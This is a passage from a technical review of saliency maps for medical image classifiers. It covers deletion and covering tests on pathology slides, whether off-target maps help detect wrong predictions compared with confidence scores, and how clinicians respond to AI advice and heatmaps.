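Every row uses the same classifier and method, yet the area ranges from 0.42 to 0.60. Deletion results from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same fill. Large differences between methods persisted across fills. Full-Grad had the best area with all six fills, and Eigen-CAM had the worst.

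A fill can score well on LPIPS by removing too little, because the distance from the original would be zero if the software left the tumour in place. Blurring has this problem, as Afshar and colleagues acknowledge, because it obscures the tissue without eliminating the information. The colour and density of the nuclei may still reveal the tumour. Filling the gap from neighbouring pixels removes more but leaves a smooth area that stands out from real tissue.

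The high area for inpainting has two possible explanations. The cruder fills may have lowered the tumour probability partly because they looked strange, in which case inpainting gives the more accurate result. Or the inpainted patches may have kept some visible tumour. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports a related problem in everyday photographs, where traces of an object at the edge of the mask can lead the generator to restore it. In one example, widening the mask removed the rose hips from the image, and the classifier's confidence fell significantly. A generator trained on normal tissue is less likely to recreate tumour, but a rim of tumour cells outside a tight mask would still be visible to the classifier.

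Afshar and colleagues argue that inpainting is the most reliable fill because its deletion curves ranked five of the seven methods correctly, compared with three for the best alternative. But they based the correct ranking on each method's overlap with the pathologists' outlines, which assumes that a more plausible map is also more faithful. An off-target map calls that assumption into question. Five of the seven methods also had nearly identical overlaps (IoUs from 0.644 to 0.648), so their order may be partly due to chance.

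On this evidence, no fill is clearly safe. Innani and colleagues advise against black or solid-colour masks and suggest blurring, inpainting from neighbouring tissue, or changing the colours slightly to imitate a different stain. Changing the colours leaves the tissue in place, so it tests for reliance on staining rather than on a region. For the lymph-node patch, a sensible minimum would be to run the test once with blurring and once with inpainting, covering the control region each time, and to trust only a result that appears with both.

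Innani and colleagues also mention ROAR (remove and retrain), which removes the highest-ranked pixels from the training images as well and trains a new network on the altered images, so the gaps are no longer unfamiliar. But the new network may learn to use evidence that the original network ignored, so ROAR can't explain a particular prediction by the original network.

### Removing tissue from whole slides

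Researchers can remove tissue from a whole slide without filling a gap, as in patch flipping. Kaczmarzyk, Kim and colleagues (2024) did this in *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers*, using attention-pooling models built on six patch encoders. They took the 49 tumour slides in the CAMELYON16 test set and removed every patch that touched an outlined metastasis. A model that depends on visible tumour should then classify all 49 slides as normal.

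The model built on the encoder UNI had classified every original test slide correctly. With the tumour removed, it still classified 27% of the slides as positive. The share fell to 22% when the researchers also removed a margin of 64 micrometres around the tumour, to 14% with 256 micrometres, and to 12% with about a millimetre. Removing the margin had little effect on the other models.

The researchers suggest that the UNI model may have learned to recognise changes that a metastasis causes in the surrounding tissue, or may have learned a poor boundary between tumour and normal tissue. Unmarked tumour just outside the outlines could produce the same pattern, but one result counts against this. When the researchers added a single tumour patch, 128 micrometres wide, to each of 80 normal slides, the model built on Phikon detected it every time and the UNI model missed it on 33. Unmarked tumour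 should therefore have affected the Phikon model more, but that model called only 14% of the tumour-free slides positive. The comparison is suggestive at best, since it used only one piece of tumour.

They also tested whether each region alone was enough for a positive prediction. Given only the patches that contained tumour, the UNI model classified 48 of the 49 tumour slides as positive. The researchers then cut a ring of tissue, about a millimetre wide, from around each metastasis and added it to normal slides. The rings from 10 of the 49 tumour slides were enough for a positive prediction on average. When the rings started 256 micrometres outside the outline, those from 7 slides were enough.

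The UNI model still classified about 13 of the 49 slides as positive after the outlined tumour was removed, and it classified all but one as positive when only the tumour was kept. On at least 12 slides, then, either the tumour or the rest of the tissue was enough for a positive result, so redundant evidence does occur in practice.

In another experiment, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues added a blue square to every normal slide to imitate a pen mark, then trained a new model. It classified the test slides perfectly, and its attention maps highlighted the metastases, yet removing the metastases did not change the predictions. The model had apparently learned to call a slide positive when the blue square was missing, a cue that removing tissue cannot identify. Adding a blue square to a tumour slide would test this more directly.

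### One slide is not the model

A covering test explains one prediction, and the same kind of tissue may matter on one slide and not on the next. *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology* (2026) examined 27 CAMELYON16 slides with scanner marks and removed the patches that seemed to be more than half background. On one tumour slide, the average tumour probability fell from 0.959 to 0.153, which turned a correct prediction into a miss in all three models tested. On another slide, it rose from 0.983 to 0.986. The prediction changed in at least one model on only 4 of the 27 slides. The drop on the first slide doesn't prove that the models relied on bare glass, because up to half of each removed patch could have been tissue.

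Moving tissue to other slides can show how general an effect is. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues studied a tumour slide that the model built on CTransPath had missed, with most of its attention on fat. When they removed the fat, the model detected the tumour, so the fat had caused the error. But when they added the same fat to the 42 other tumour slides that this model had classified correctly, it missed only one. The fat's effect evidently depended on what else was on the original slide, so a general warning that the model mistakes fat for normal tissue would have been an exaggeration.

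Removing tissue also doesn't show which of its properties matters. Newer methods use generated images to change one property at a time. *CPathOGen* (2026) replaces one patch of a breast cancer slide with a synthetic one whose nuclei differ from the original's by a chosen amount, and measures the change in predicted five-year survival. *SCALE* (2026) edits tissue across the whole slide and runs the original model on the result. These methods could show, for example, whether a model responds to the size of the nuclei or their colour. But they depend on the generator changing nothing else that the model can detect.

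### Turning a heatmap into a hypothesis

"The model looks at the tissue around the tumour" is too vague to test. Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Explainable to Explained AI* that a Grad-CAM map is only a measurement. For them, an explanation must describe in words what the model does and predict its output on new images.

One study tested a published account of a model that predicts risk from colorectal cancer slides. In this account, healthy glands and immune cells lower the predicted risk, and tumour growing into fat raises it. The researchers moved a window across real tissue in small steps, so that each feature gradually came into view, and tracked how the model's output changed. This method requires no masks or artificial tissue.

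Only the claim about fat held up consistently. Healthy glands raised the risk score instead of lowering it, and the researchers often saw very high scores for glands elsewhere. Immune cells raised the score in the example shown but had low scores in many other places. But a moving window loses tissue on one side as it gains tissue on the other, so part of each change may come from the tissue that left the view. The researchers also chose the locations themselves, so their examples are enough to refute a general claim but not to establish how often it fails.

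To compare explanations on more images, Schirris and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o describe 132 patches, then predict from each description and a given explanation whether the risk model's score would be high or low. The detailed explanation achieved an AUC of 0.62, where 0.5 is chance, and the crude rule that tumour raises the score and immune cells lower it achieved the same. Reversing the crude rule gave 0.38, which suggests that GPT-4o followed the explanations. The test could separate good explanations from bad ones, but it gave no reason to prefer the detailed explanation to the crude rule.

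Schuhmacher, Schörner and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for falsifiable explanations of machine learning models*, published in the journal *Medical Image Analysis*, require a hypothesis about the tissue itself. They describe a classifier that turns data $x$ into a label $y$ and a second output $h$, such as a heatmap:

$$f(x)=(y,h)$$

An explanation is then a falsifiable hypothesis that connects $h$ with the physical sample. For the lymph-node patch, one such hypothesis is that the cells under the peak are tumour cells, which predicts that they will take up a cytokeratin stain.

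Their own example is a network that detects colorectal cancer in infrared images of unstained tissue. It learned only from sample labels, but it produces an activation map and calculates the label from the map's average over the tissue. The training objective discouraged it from marking the whole sample. The researchers hypothesised that activation corresponds to "tumor and associated structures". Because infrared imaging leaves the tissue unaltered, they could stain the same section with haematoxylin and eosin afterwards and check the map against a measurement the network had never used. But unless they specify the "associated structures" in advance, almost any activation near a tumour could count as a success.

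This network calculates its label from the map. Schuhmacher and colleagues show that Grad-CAM also fits their definition, with $h$ calculated from the trained model and the image, but the definition then allows a map that has nothing to do with the label. A stain can confirm that the tissue under a Grad-CAM peak is tumour, but only a covering test can establish that the model used that tissue, so an off-target Grad-CAM map needs both tests. *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* extends the framework to MIL models, where the labels that the model infers for individual patches replace $h$.

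### A second look and a second hospital

If covering the highlighted tissue lowers the classifier's score, the next step is to find out what the tissue is. The pathologist should review it without seeing the heatmap or the original outline, and use a cytokeratin stain for doubtful cases.

If the highlighted tissue contains no tumour, the model is using either a real sign of disease or a shortcut, and covering parts of slides from the same hospital can't show which. The same limit applies to a reassuring-looking result in *Towards interpretable prediction of recurrence risk in breast cancer* (Kaczmarzyk, Van Alsten and colleagues, 2026). Removing the tumour lowered high predictions of recurrence risk with all 14 encoders tested, but the researchers caution that such experiments reveal what drives the model, not the biology of the disease.

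Slides from a second hospital let us check separately whether the model still responds to the marked tissue and whether that tissue still accompanies the disease. Suppose the marked tissue is dense connective tissue. If covering it lowers the score at both hospitals, and it is more common near metastases at both, it is probably a real sign. If the model responds to it at both hospitals but it accompanies metastases only at the first, it is a shortcut. If the model stops responding to it at the second hospital, the result is ambiguous, because the model may have relied on the first hospital's staining or may fail to recognise a real sign in different colours.

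Even a consistent result can mislead if both hospitals' data contain the same shortcut, as DeGrave and colleagues warned for chest radiographs. Innani and colleagues note that pathology studies rarely test whether explanations hold across hospitals.

### From result to reading

The table assumes that the controls had little effect and that the results were similar with at least two fills.

| Result | Reading it supports | What stays undecided |
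|---|---|---|
| A perturbation method peaks inside the lesion | The map may misreport the model | Which of the two methods is wrong |
| Covering the lesion lowers the score; covering the marked tissue doesn't | The map misreports the model | Whether the model uses the tumour's structure or its staining |
| Covering the marked tissue lowers the score; covering the lesion doesn't | The model depends on the marked tissue | Whether this is missed tumour, a real sign or a shortcut |
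| Covering either region lowers the score | The model uses both | What the marked tissue is |
| Only covering both lowers the score | The evidence is redundant | Which region would prevail if they conflicted |
| Covering both has no effect | The evidence lies elsewhere, is spread across the image, or is the absence of a feature | Which of these applies |
| The marked tissue raises the score of a normal patch | The marked tissue can be enough for a positive prediction | Whether it is a sign of disease |
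| Blind review or a stain finds tumour under the peak | The annotation is incomplete | Whether the model used that tumour, unless covering it lowered the score |
| No tumour is found, and the tissue affects the score and accompanies disease at both hospitals | The model uses a real sign outside the lesion | Whether both hospitals share a shortcut |
| No tumour is found, and the tissue affects the score at both hospitals but accompanies disease at only one | The model uses a shortcut | Which property of the tissue it responds to |
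| The tissue affects the score at only one hospital | The response depends on local conditions | Whether the model uses a shortcut or fails to recognise a real sign elsewhere |

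## Whether an off-target map signals a wrong prediction

A busy department doesn't have time for covering tests, special stains and slides from a second hospital for every patient. Using the saliency map as a warning would be quicker. If the highlighted tissue looks wrong, the doctor distrusts the predicted label and checks the case again. This helps only if off-target maps are clearly more common among wrong predictions than among correct ones.

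### What the alarm adds to the error rate

Suppose a classifier reports the disease 1,000 times, and 100 of these reports are wrong. The map is off-target in 40% of the correct reports and 50% of the wrong ones.

| | Map off-target | Map on-target | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct calls | 360 | 540 | 900 |
| Wrong calls | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 410 | 590 | 1,000 |
| Share wrong | 12.2% | 8.5% | 10% |

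Of the 410 predictions with off-target maps, 50 are wrong. That is about 12%, compared with 10% of all predictions. A doctor who rechecked those 410 would find 50 errors, while rechecking 410 predictions at random would find about 41. The other 50 errors have on-target maps, so this check would miss them.

In terms of odds, the alarm multiplies the odds of an error by the ratio of the two off-target rates:

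$$\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{off-target})}{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{off-target})}=\frac{100}{900}\times\frac{0.50}{0.40}\approx 0.14$$

Here, off-target maps are only 1.25 times as common for wrong predictions as for correct ones. That ratio would have to be 9 for half of the off-target maps to accompany wrong predictions, for instance if maps were off-target for 90% of wrong predictions and 10% of correct ones.

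An accurate classifier whose maps are usually off-target can't come close to that. The share of off-target maps that come with wrong predictions can't exceed the error rate divided by the share of maps that are off-target. The brain MRI network that Akter and colleagues trained was wrong in about 6% of images, and its maps peaked outside the tumour in 73%. Even if every wrong prediction had an off-target map, only 6/73, or about 8%, of the off-target maps would come with wrong predictions. The multi-cancer classifier of Sebukpor and colleagues is more extreme, with 99.85% accuracy and a mean IoU of 0.08. Unless it did much worse on the images with lesion masks, nearly all of its poorly placed maps came with correct predictions.

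A new patient's image has no expert's outline to compare the map with, and a false positive has no lesion to outline. Using off-target maps to flag wrong predictions in everyday practice therefore needs a substitute for the outline, such as a doctor's impression of the map or a program that measures how much of the map lies in the right organ.

### Failure detection and the confidence baseline

Researchers call the general problem failure detection. The aim is to score each prediction, without knowing the right answer, so that wrong predictions tend to get lower scores. The simplest candidate is the classifier's own confidence, such as its highest softmax probability.

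Jaeger, Lüth and Klein (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared methods from several lines of research and found that this simple baseline performed best overall. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) tested more advanced scores on medical images and found that none beat the baseline consistently across datasets.

An off-target saliency map helps detect wrong predictions only if it adds information to the confidence score, which every classifier already provides. Even a map that tracks errors may not do this. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), the CheXlocalize study, reports that Grad-CAM located findings better when the classifier was more confident. To the extent that this holds, a misplaced map adds little to what a low confidence score already indicates.

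The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) for failure detection. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Chance level is 0.5. The classifier's ordinary AUROC instead measures how well the classifier separates images with the disease from images without it.

In the example with 1,000 calls, let the score be 1 for an on-target map and 0 for an off-target one. The correct call has the higher score in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of pairs, and the two scores are equal in 50%, so

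$$\text{AUROC}_f=0.30+\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.50=0.55$$

### A test across hospitals

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether saliency maps improve failure detection on chest radiographs. They trained a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on radiographs from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They evaluated both on 21,834 other NIH radiographs, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions, one for each of up to 12 findings per radiograph.

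The networks reported a finding when its probability exceeded a threshold that the researchers had tuned on NIH images. Between 47% and 66% of these positive predictions were wrong, depending on the network and the source, so errors were far more common than in the example above. The thresholds also transferred badly. DenseNet-121 detected 42.4% of the cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford, although it ranked the Stanford radiographs reasonably well, with an ordinary AUROC of 0.83. A warning for individual patients would be most useful in this situation.

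As their confidence score, the researchers used the decision margin, the distance in log odds between the predicted probability $p$ and the threshold $t$:

$$m=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

With a threshold of 0.30, a probability of 0.94 has a margin of 3.6, and one of 0.35 has a margin of 0.2. A second score measured how closely the predictions for a radiograph and its mirror image agreed.

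To judge the maps without lesion outlines, they calculated the enrichment of a region around the lungs and heart. An enrichment of 1 means that the region holds the share of the map's score that its size would predict. They did this for Grad-CAM and, on smaller samples, for LIME and SHAP. SHAP divides the classifier's score among the pixels by comparing the radiograph with a set of reference radiographs.

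The maps often missed the finding. On 520 findings from Stanford that radiologists had also marked, the Grad-CAM peak fell inside the reference outline 57.5% of the time for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for ViT-B/16. The radiologists' hit rate was 88.8%. Over all annotated findings from Hanoi, the models' rates were 32.7% and 22.4%. But hit rates are measured only on images that contain the finding, so they can't show whether a badly placed map predicts a false positive.

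The table gives the AUROC for failure detection among the positive calls, using Grad-CAM maps. "Combined" means the margin together with the mirror-image score.

| Network and source | Margin | Enrichment | Combined | Combined plus enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.625 | 0.616 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.669 | 0.646 |
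| ViT-B/16, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
| ViT-B/16, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | 0.664 | 0.668 |
| ViT-B/16, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | 0.676 | 0.678 |

The margin was a modest signal, but it beat enrichment in every row. Enrichment was clearly informative only for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi.

The main test was whether adding enrichment to the combined score would better separate correct calls from wrong ones. Chapagai and colleagues fitted the combination on half of the NIH test patients, as a developer would before selling a classifier to other hospitals, and evaluated it on the remaining NIH patients and the other two sources. No confidence interval for the change in AUROC extended above 0.0104, so adding enrichment would correctly order at most about 11 more of every 1,000 pairs of a correct and a wrong call.

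In Hanoi, selecting positive calls by margin reduced the share of wrong calls more than selecting by enrichment. Of all DenseNet-121's positive calls there, 56.6% were wrong, compared with 42.1% of the half with the largest margins and 50.3% of the half with the highest enrichment. At NIH, selecting by enrichment was slightly worse than keeping every call.

Enrichment was in fact related to missed findings, but in the opposite direction from an off-target alarm. When DenseNet-121 wrongly classified a finding as absent, its evidence was more concentrated on the chest than when the finding was truly absent. In Hanoi the AUROC was 0.221, so reversing the score would give 0.779. In most of these misses the evidence was strong but stayed just below the threshold, and the margin detected them better, with an AUROC of 0.842.

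After the researchers refitted the combination with labelled cases from each hospital, enrichment improved the detection of missed findings by 0.030 and 0.052 for the two networks at Stanford and by 0.024 for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi. They suggest that a hospital with labelled cases should use them to adjust its thresholds rather than refit the combination, which seems sensible given how badly the thresholds had transferred.

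### A relation that changed with the hospital

For DenseNet-121, adding enrichment lowered the error detector's AUROC in Hanoi from 0.669 to 0.646. At NIH, calls with more concentrated maps had been wrong slightly more often than others with the same margin and mirror-image score, so the fitted detector gave them a slightly higher predicted chance of error. In Hanoi, calls with more concentrated maps were more often correct, so this adjustment was in the wrong direction.

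Enrichment's AUROC of 0.484 at NIH was barely distinguishable from chance, so "reversed" is a strong word for the change in enrichment alone. But the change was not limited to Grad-CAM. LIME's AUROC rose from 0.496 at NIH to 0.600 in Hanoi, and SHAP's rose from 0.454 to 0.556.

Much of the change probably came from the mix of findings. In Hanoi, DenseNet-121's maps for an enlarged heart had a median enrichment of 1.94, while its maps for infiltration, a hazy area in the lung, had a median of 1.33. Infiltration was present on 18% of the NIH test radiographs but on only 58 of the 3,000 from Hanoi (about 2%). The network reported it 195 times in Hanoi, so at least 137 of those predictions, or 70%, were wrong. So many errors on a finding with spread-out maps would be enough to make such maps look like a sign of error there.

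Within a single finding, enrichment barely distinguished correct calls from wrong ones, with a median AUROC per finding of 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. An alarm based on enrichment would therefore mostly reflect which finding the network had reported, which a doctor can already read from the label.

Refitting the detector with labelled cases from Hanoi corrected the direction but did not reliably improve performance on positive calls. The AUROC rose by 0.009, with a confidence interval from −0.008 to 0.024.

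Saliency maps may be more useful for monitoring a model across a hospital's patients than for checking its prediction for one patient. DenseNet-121's maps were less concentrated at Stanford than at NIH for five of six findings, so a hospital could treat a drop in average enrichment as a sign that its images differ from the training data. But the transformer's maps became more concentrated for some findings and less for others, and a shift doesn't show whether the predictions have become less reliable.

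### Why a wrong prediction can have a plausible map

Before negative values are removed, DenseNet-121's Grad-CAM map adds up to the class score minus a constant, as ResNet-50's does. Chapagai and colleagues describe such a map as a spatial rearrangement of the evidence in the score, which makes it a poor independent check on that score. Graziani and colleagues found higher CAM values in the tumour patches their network recognised than in those it missed. In a network of this kind, the map's total largely reflects the score, so these higher values do not by themselves show that the map reveals errors independently of the score.

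The location of the evidence could still have helped identify wrong predictions, because enrichment was almost unrelated to the margin for positive calls and so wasn't redundant with it. But a confident false positive requires strong evidence, and the structures on a radiograph that resemble disease are in the chest, where real disease would be.

The same can happen in a lymph node. Suppose the 224 × 224 patch contained no metastasis, only a cluster of histiocytes that the network mistook for tumour cells. The tumour score would be high and the map would peak on the cluster. A pathologist who glanced at the overlay would see the heat on a group of large, unusual cells, a plausible place for a metastasis, and would have to examine the cells themselves to find the mistake.

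A map can also highlight a real abnormality when the network's prediction is wrong. In *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) examined 1,528 integrated-gradients maps from three networks on radiographs from the Hanoi collection. When a network reported the wrong finding, more of its maps' score still fell on real abnormalities than expected by chance, by a pooled 9.8%. Even for correct predictions, at most about 15% of a map's score fell inside the radiologists' boxes. For one network, about half of the missed findings were "attentive" misses, in which the map covered the abnormality that the network failed to report. Zain and colleagues conclude that overlap between a map and the annotated boxes should not count as evidence of a correct diagnosis.

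That study used one collection and had no confidence baseline. A 2026 preprint by Ademola and Bodhani did combine explanation quality with confidence to decide when a classifier should refer a radiograph to a human. According to Chapagai and colleagues, the preprint also used only one dataset and found only marginal gains.

In the opposite case, every map is off-target and every prediction is right, as happened when Hägele and colleagues put a small square in the corner of every cancer patch. Using off-target maps as a warning would have flagged only correct predictions. It would have revealed a serious fault in the classifier, which would make errors when the square was missing, but it could not have identified a wrong prediction in that test set. Off-target maps can therefore be good evidence about a model even when they don't help identify which patients it has misclassified.

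### What the chest radiograph test leaves open

The strongest objection to Chapagai and colleagues' result is that their measure is very lenient. The region around the lungs and heart contained nearly all of the area that radiologists had annotated, but also a large area that they had not. A map that highlights the top of the left lung counts as well placed even if the reported finding is fluid at the bottom of the right one. For DenseNet-121, fewer than 3% of positive calls had maps that were off-target by this standard (an enrichment below 1). A radiologist might notice mismatches within the chest that enrichment does not capture.

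The study did not test whether radiologists could spot wrong predictions from the maps. It also tested only one summary of each map, its concentration. The explanation methods often disagreed, and the researchers mention that this disagreement might be a better warning than concentration.

Errors in the NIH labels may have hidden some of the signal. Software extracted those labels from radiology reports, and some apparent false positives were probably real findings that the labels had missed, so their maps would look plausible. Label errors can't explain the whole result, because groups of radiologists labelled the images from Stanford and Hanoi, and enrichment did not improve the detector on those images either.

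Some findings were rare, with only 10 lung lesions and 16 cases of pneumothorax in the Stanford set. The researchers also added the single-finding analyses and the refitted detectors after the planned analyses, so the explanation for the reversal is less certain than the failure to improve on confidence.

### Misplaced maps among pathology errors

Some pathology studies, however, seem to link off-target maps to wrong predictions. In *Ulcerative Colitis, LAIR1 and TOX2 Expression, and Colorectal Cancer*, Carreras, Roncador and Hamoudi (2024) trained a ResNet-18 to sort patches of bowel tissue into ulcerative colitis (a chronic inflammation), cancer and normal colon. It was 99% accurate on the test patches. The researchers reviewed the misclassified patches and concluded that, in most cases, either the patch was not diagnostic or the Grad-CAM map highlighted the wrong region. In their examples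 of correct predictions, the maps highlight the lining of the bowel and the inflamed tissue beneath it.

This is a reasonable way to look for causes of error, but it can't show that a misplaced map predicts an error. That also depends on how often maps are misplaced when the prediction is correct, which a few examples can't establish. The test set held about 17,050 patches, so 99% accuracy means roughly 170 errors and 16,880 correct predictions. Suppose the map was misplaced in 60% of the errors, or 102 patches. The table shows how much the value of a misplaced map as a warning sign would then depend on how often correct predictions also have one.

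| Correct predictions with a misplaced map | Number of patches | Share of misplaced maps that signal an error |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10,128 | 1% |
| 5% | 844 | 11% |
| 0.5% | 84 | 55% |

All three rows are compatible with a review of the errors alone.

The reviewers also knew that the predictions were wrong. Someone looking for the cause of a mistake will more readily call a highlighted region incorrect than someone who believes the label is right. Mixing correct and wrong predictions and hiding the labels would prevent this bias.

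Carreras and colleagues also report errors that the saliency maps did not signal. They gave the network tissue from ten more patients with ulcerative colitis whose biopsies showed little or no change, and it classified most of them as normal colon. The maps focused on the lining of the bowel, one of the areas highlighted in correct predictions. The errors are understandable, since the tissue may have looked close to normal. The 99% accuracy also deserves caution because the researchers pooled patches from all patients before dividing them into training and test sets, which they acknowledge can leak information between the two.

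The lung tissue classifier of Jamil and colleagues sometimes confused the two cancers it had to distinguish, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. The maps for these misclassified patches also highlighted plausible-looking tissue, although no pathologist's outlines were available to check them. When both possible labels are cancers, a map can highlight the tumour whichever label the network predicts.

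### The nearest test in pathology

In *A multi-task and explainable swin transformer framework for cross-scale computational pathology*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared correct and wrong predictions on patches of stomach and bowel tissue. They measured the distance between the centre of the saliency map and the centre of the annotated region. The distance averaged 42.6 pixels for misclassified patches (standard deviation 9.8) and 23.4 pixels for correctly classified ones (standard deviation 6.7).

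This is a large difference. If both sets of distances follow a roughly normal distribution, the AUROC for failure detection would be

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{42.6-23.4}{\sqrt{9.8^2+6.7^2}}\right)\approx 0.95$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Nothing in the chest radiograph study came close to that for positive calls.

But the distance between the map and the lesion can be calculated only with the annotation, and a laboratory that has the annotation already knows what the tissue is. The comparison may also be partly circular, because a saliency map usually explains the class that the network predicted. If a patch contains tumour and mucus and the network classifies it as mucus, the map should highlight the mucus, which lies some distance from the annotated tumour. The wrong label would then cause the displacement. In one example from Feng and colleagues, the network misclassified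 tumour as mucus, and the centre of the map lay more than 50 pixels from the lesion. A pathologist without the annotation would see the label "mucus" and a map highlighting something like mucus, with no obvious mismatch.

Poor image quality may also explain part of the difference. The displacement was larger in patches with low contrast (a correlation of −0.46) and blurred structures (0.58), and both could also make classification harder. If so, an automatic check of image quality might catch many of the same errors without a map. Feng and colleagues did not compare the displacement with the network's confidence.

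They also had three pathologists review 100 predictions with their maps, without seeing one another's answers. On average, the pathologists found that the highlighted area matched the diagnostic structures in 86% of images. The paper doesn't report separate figures for correct and wrong predictions, which would have been a direct test of whether a map that looks wrong to a pathologist signals an error.

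No pathology study seems to have made the full comparison that Chapagai and colleagues made on radiographs. Such a study would need a measure of the map that doesn't require a lesion outline, such as a blinded pathologist's rating or the share of the map's score in tissue that a separate program identifies as tumour. Researchers would calculate this measure for both correct and wrong predictions, at the training hospital and at others, and test whether it helps identify wrong predictions beyond what the decision margin already does. Innani and colleagues consider plain gradient maps generally insufficient on their own for quality assurance in pathology, partly because they lack this kind of quantitative validation.

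The result for radiographs may not carry over to lymph node patches. A chest has a fixed layout, so "inside the chest" is an easy standard to meet, while a lymph node has no region where a metastasis has to be. A pathologist's rating could discriminate better than enrichment, or worse, because a single patch has few landmarks. The test would also need many errors. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes only 100 errors in 10,000 patches, and if most come from a few difficult slides, they amount to far fewer than 100 independent cases.

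## How clinicians respond to a map that disagrees with them

A doctor who sees a label with a saliency map can make a serious mistake by rejecting a correct label because the map looks wrong, or by accepting a wrong label because the map looks right. In the lymph-node patch, a pathologist might dismiss a real metastasis because the heat peaks beside it, and in another patch might report a harmless cluster of histiocytes as tumour because the heat peaks on it.

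In the example of 1,000 positive calls, a doctor who rejected all 410 calls with off-target maps would reject 360 correct calls along with 50 errors. That doctor would be right 590 times, compared with 900 for a doctor who ignored the maps and accepted every call. In practice, doctors also examine the tissue, so only experiments with doctors reading images can show whether a map improves their judgement.

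### Wrong advice without a map

Pathologists sometimes follow wrong advice even when no map supports it. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 28 pathologists, residents and other trained pathology staff estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue patches. At least two weeks later, they assessed the same patches again with a neural network's estimate beside each one. The network was accurate on about half of the patches and made large errors on some of the others.

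On average, the advice improved participants' estimates. Their mean distance from the correct percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points when they had unlimited time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 points when they had ten seconds per patch.

The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for direct DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the network's advice, a participant switched to the network's side of the threshold. These switches corrected 29 errors but created 38 new ones, even though the average estimate improved.

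The 38 new errors are the study's measure of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking. They are 7% of the 560 estimates, but this figure understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because the 560 include cases in which the network was right or the participant was already wrong, where this kind of error could not occur. If it was possible in only 150 cases, for instance, the rate would be 25%. But people's estimates vary from day to day, and some of the 38 might have crossed the threshold without any advice. A control group that made both estimates unaided would have shown how many.

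Time pressure didn't change the number of new errors, which was 19 both with and without the countdown. But the wrong estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, analysed the same experiment for anchoring, the pull that a number exerts on later estimates. They treated the final estimate $F$ as a mixture of the participant's first estimate $I$ and the network's advice $A$:

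$$F=(1-w)\,I+w\,A$$

If a pathologist first estimates 30%, the network estimates 10% and the pathologist settles on 20%, the weight $w$ given to the network's advice is 0.5, and the pathologist's estimate has crossed the 25% threshold. In the study's statistical model, the advice had nearly as much influence as the participant's own first estimate, and more under time pressure. Participants who were experienced or had been confident in their unaided estimates relied on the advice less.

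Rosbach and colleagues note that it is generally reasonable to give half the weight to well-meant advice from an independent source, so a clinician who moves halfway towards the advice isn't necessarily biased. Moving halfway does harm when the clinician can't tell good advice from bad, a distinction that a saliency map is supposed to help with.

Advice can also reinforce a pathologist's existing mistake. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, a further analysis of the experiment, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) found that participants relied more on the network when its advice was close to their own mistaken estimate, and were more confident when the two agreed. This is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. Agreement between independent estimates is normally a good reason for confidence, but it misleads when both contain the same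 error.

The advice in this experiment was only a number. Rosbach and colleagues also describe an earlier study of explanations, in which clinicians decided whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. They used the explanations to justify their first decision but did not abandon it when an explanation contradicted it. If pathologists treat saliency maps the same way, an on-target map will mostly make them more confident, and an off-target map will seldom change their decision.

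### Heat outside the lungs

In a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heatmaps would help clinicians notice that a model was biased (described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They reviewed case descriptions and chest radiographs of patients with respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, 226 saw a model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone.

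Without help, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points on its own and by 4.4 points with heatmaps. Deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and heatmaps did not help the clinicians recover the lost accuracy.

One of the biased models gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. The researchers had trained it to predict age, and its heatmap highlighted the bones, whose density changes with age, instead of the lungs. In one example, the patient didn't have pneumonia and the highlighted area was clearly outside the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, even though the off-target map was a valid sign of a problem with the model.

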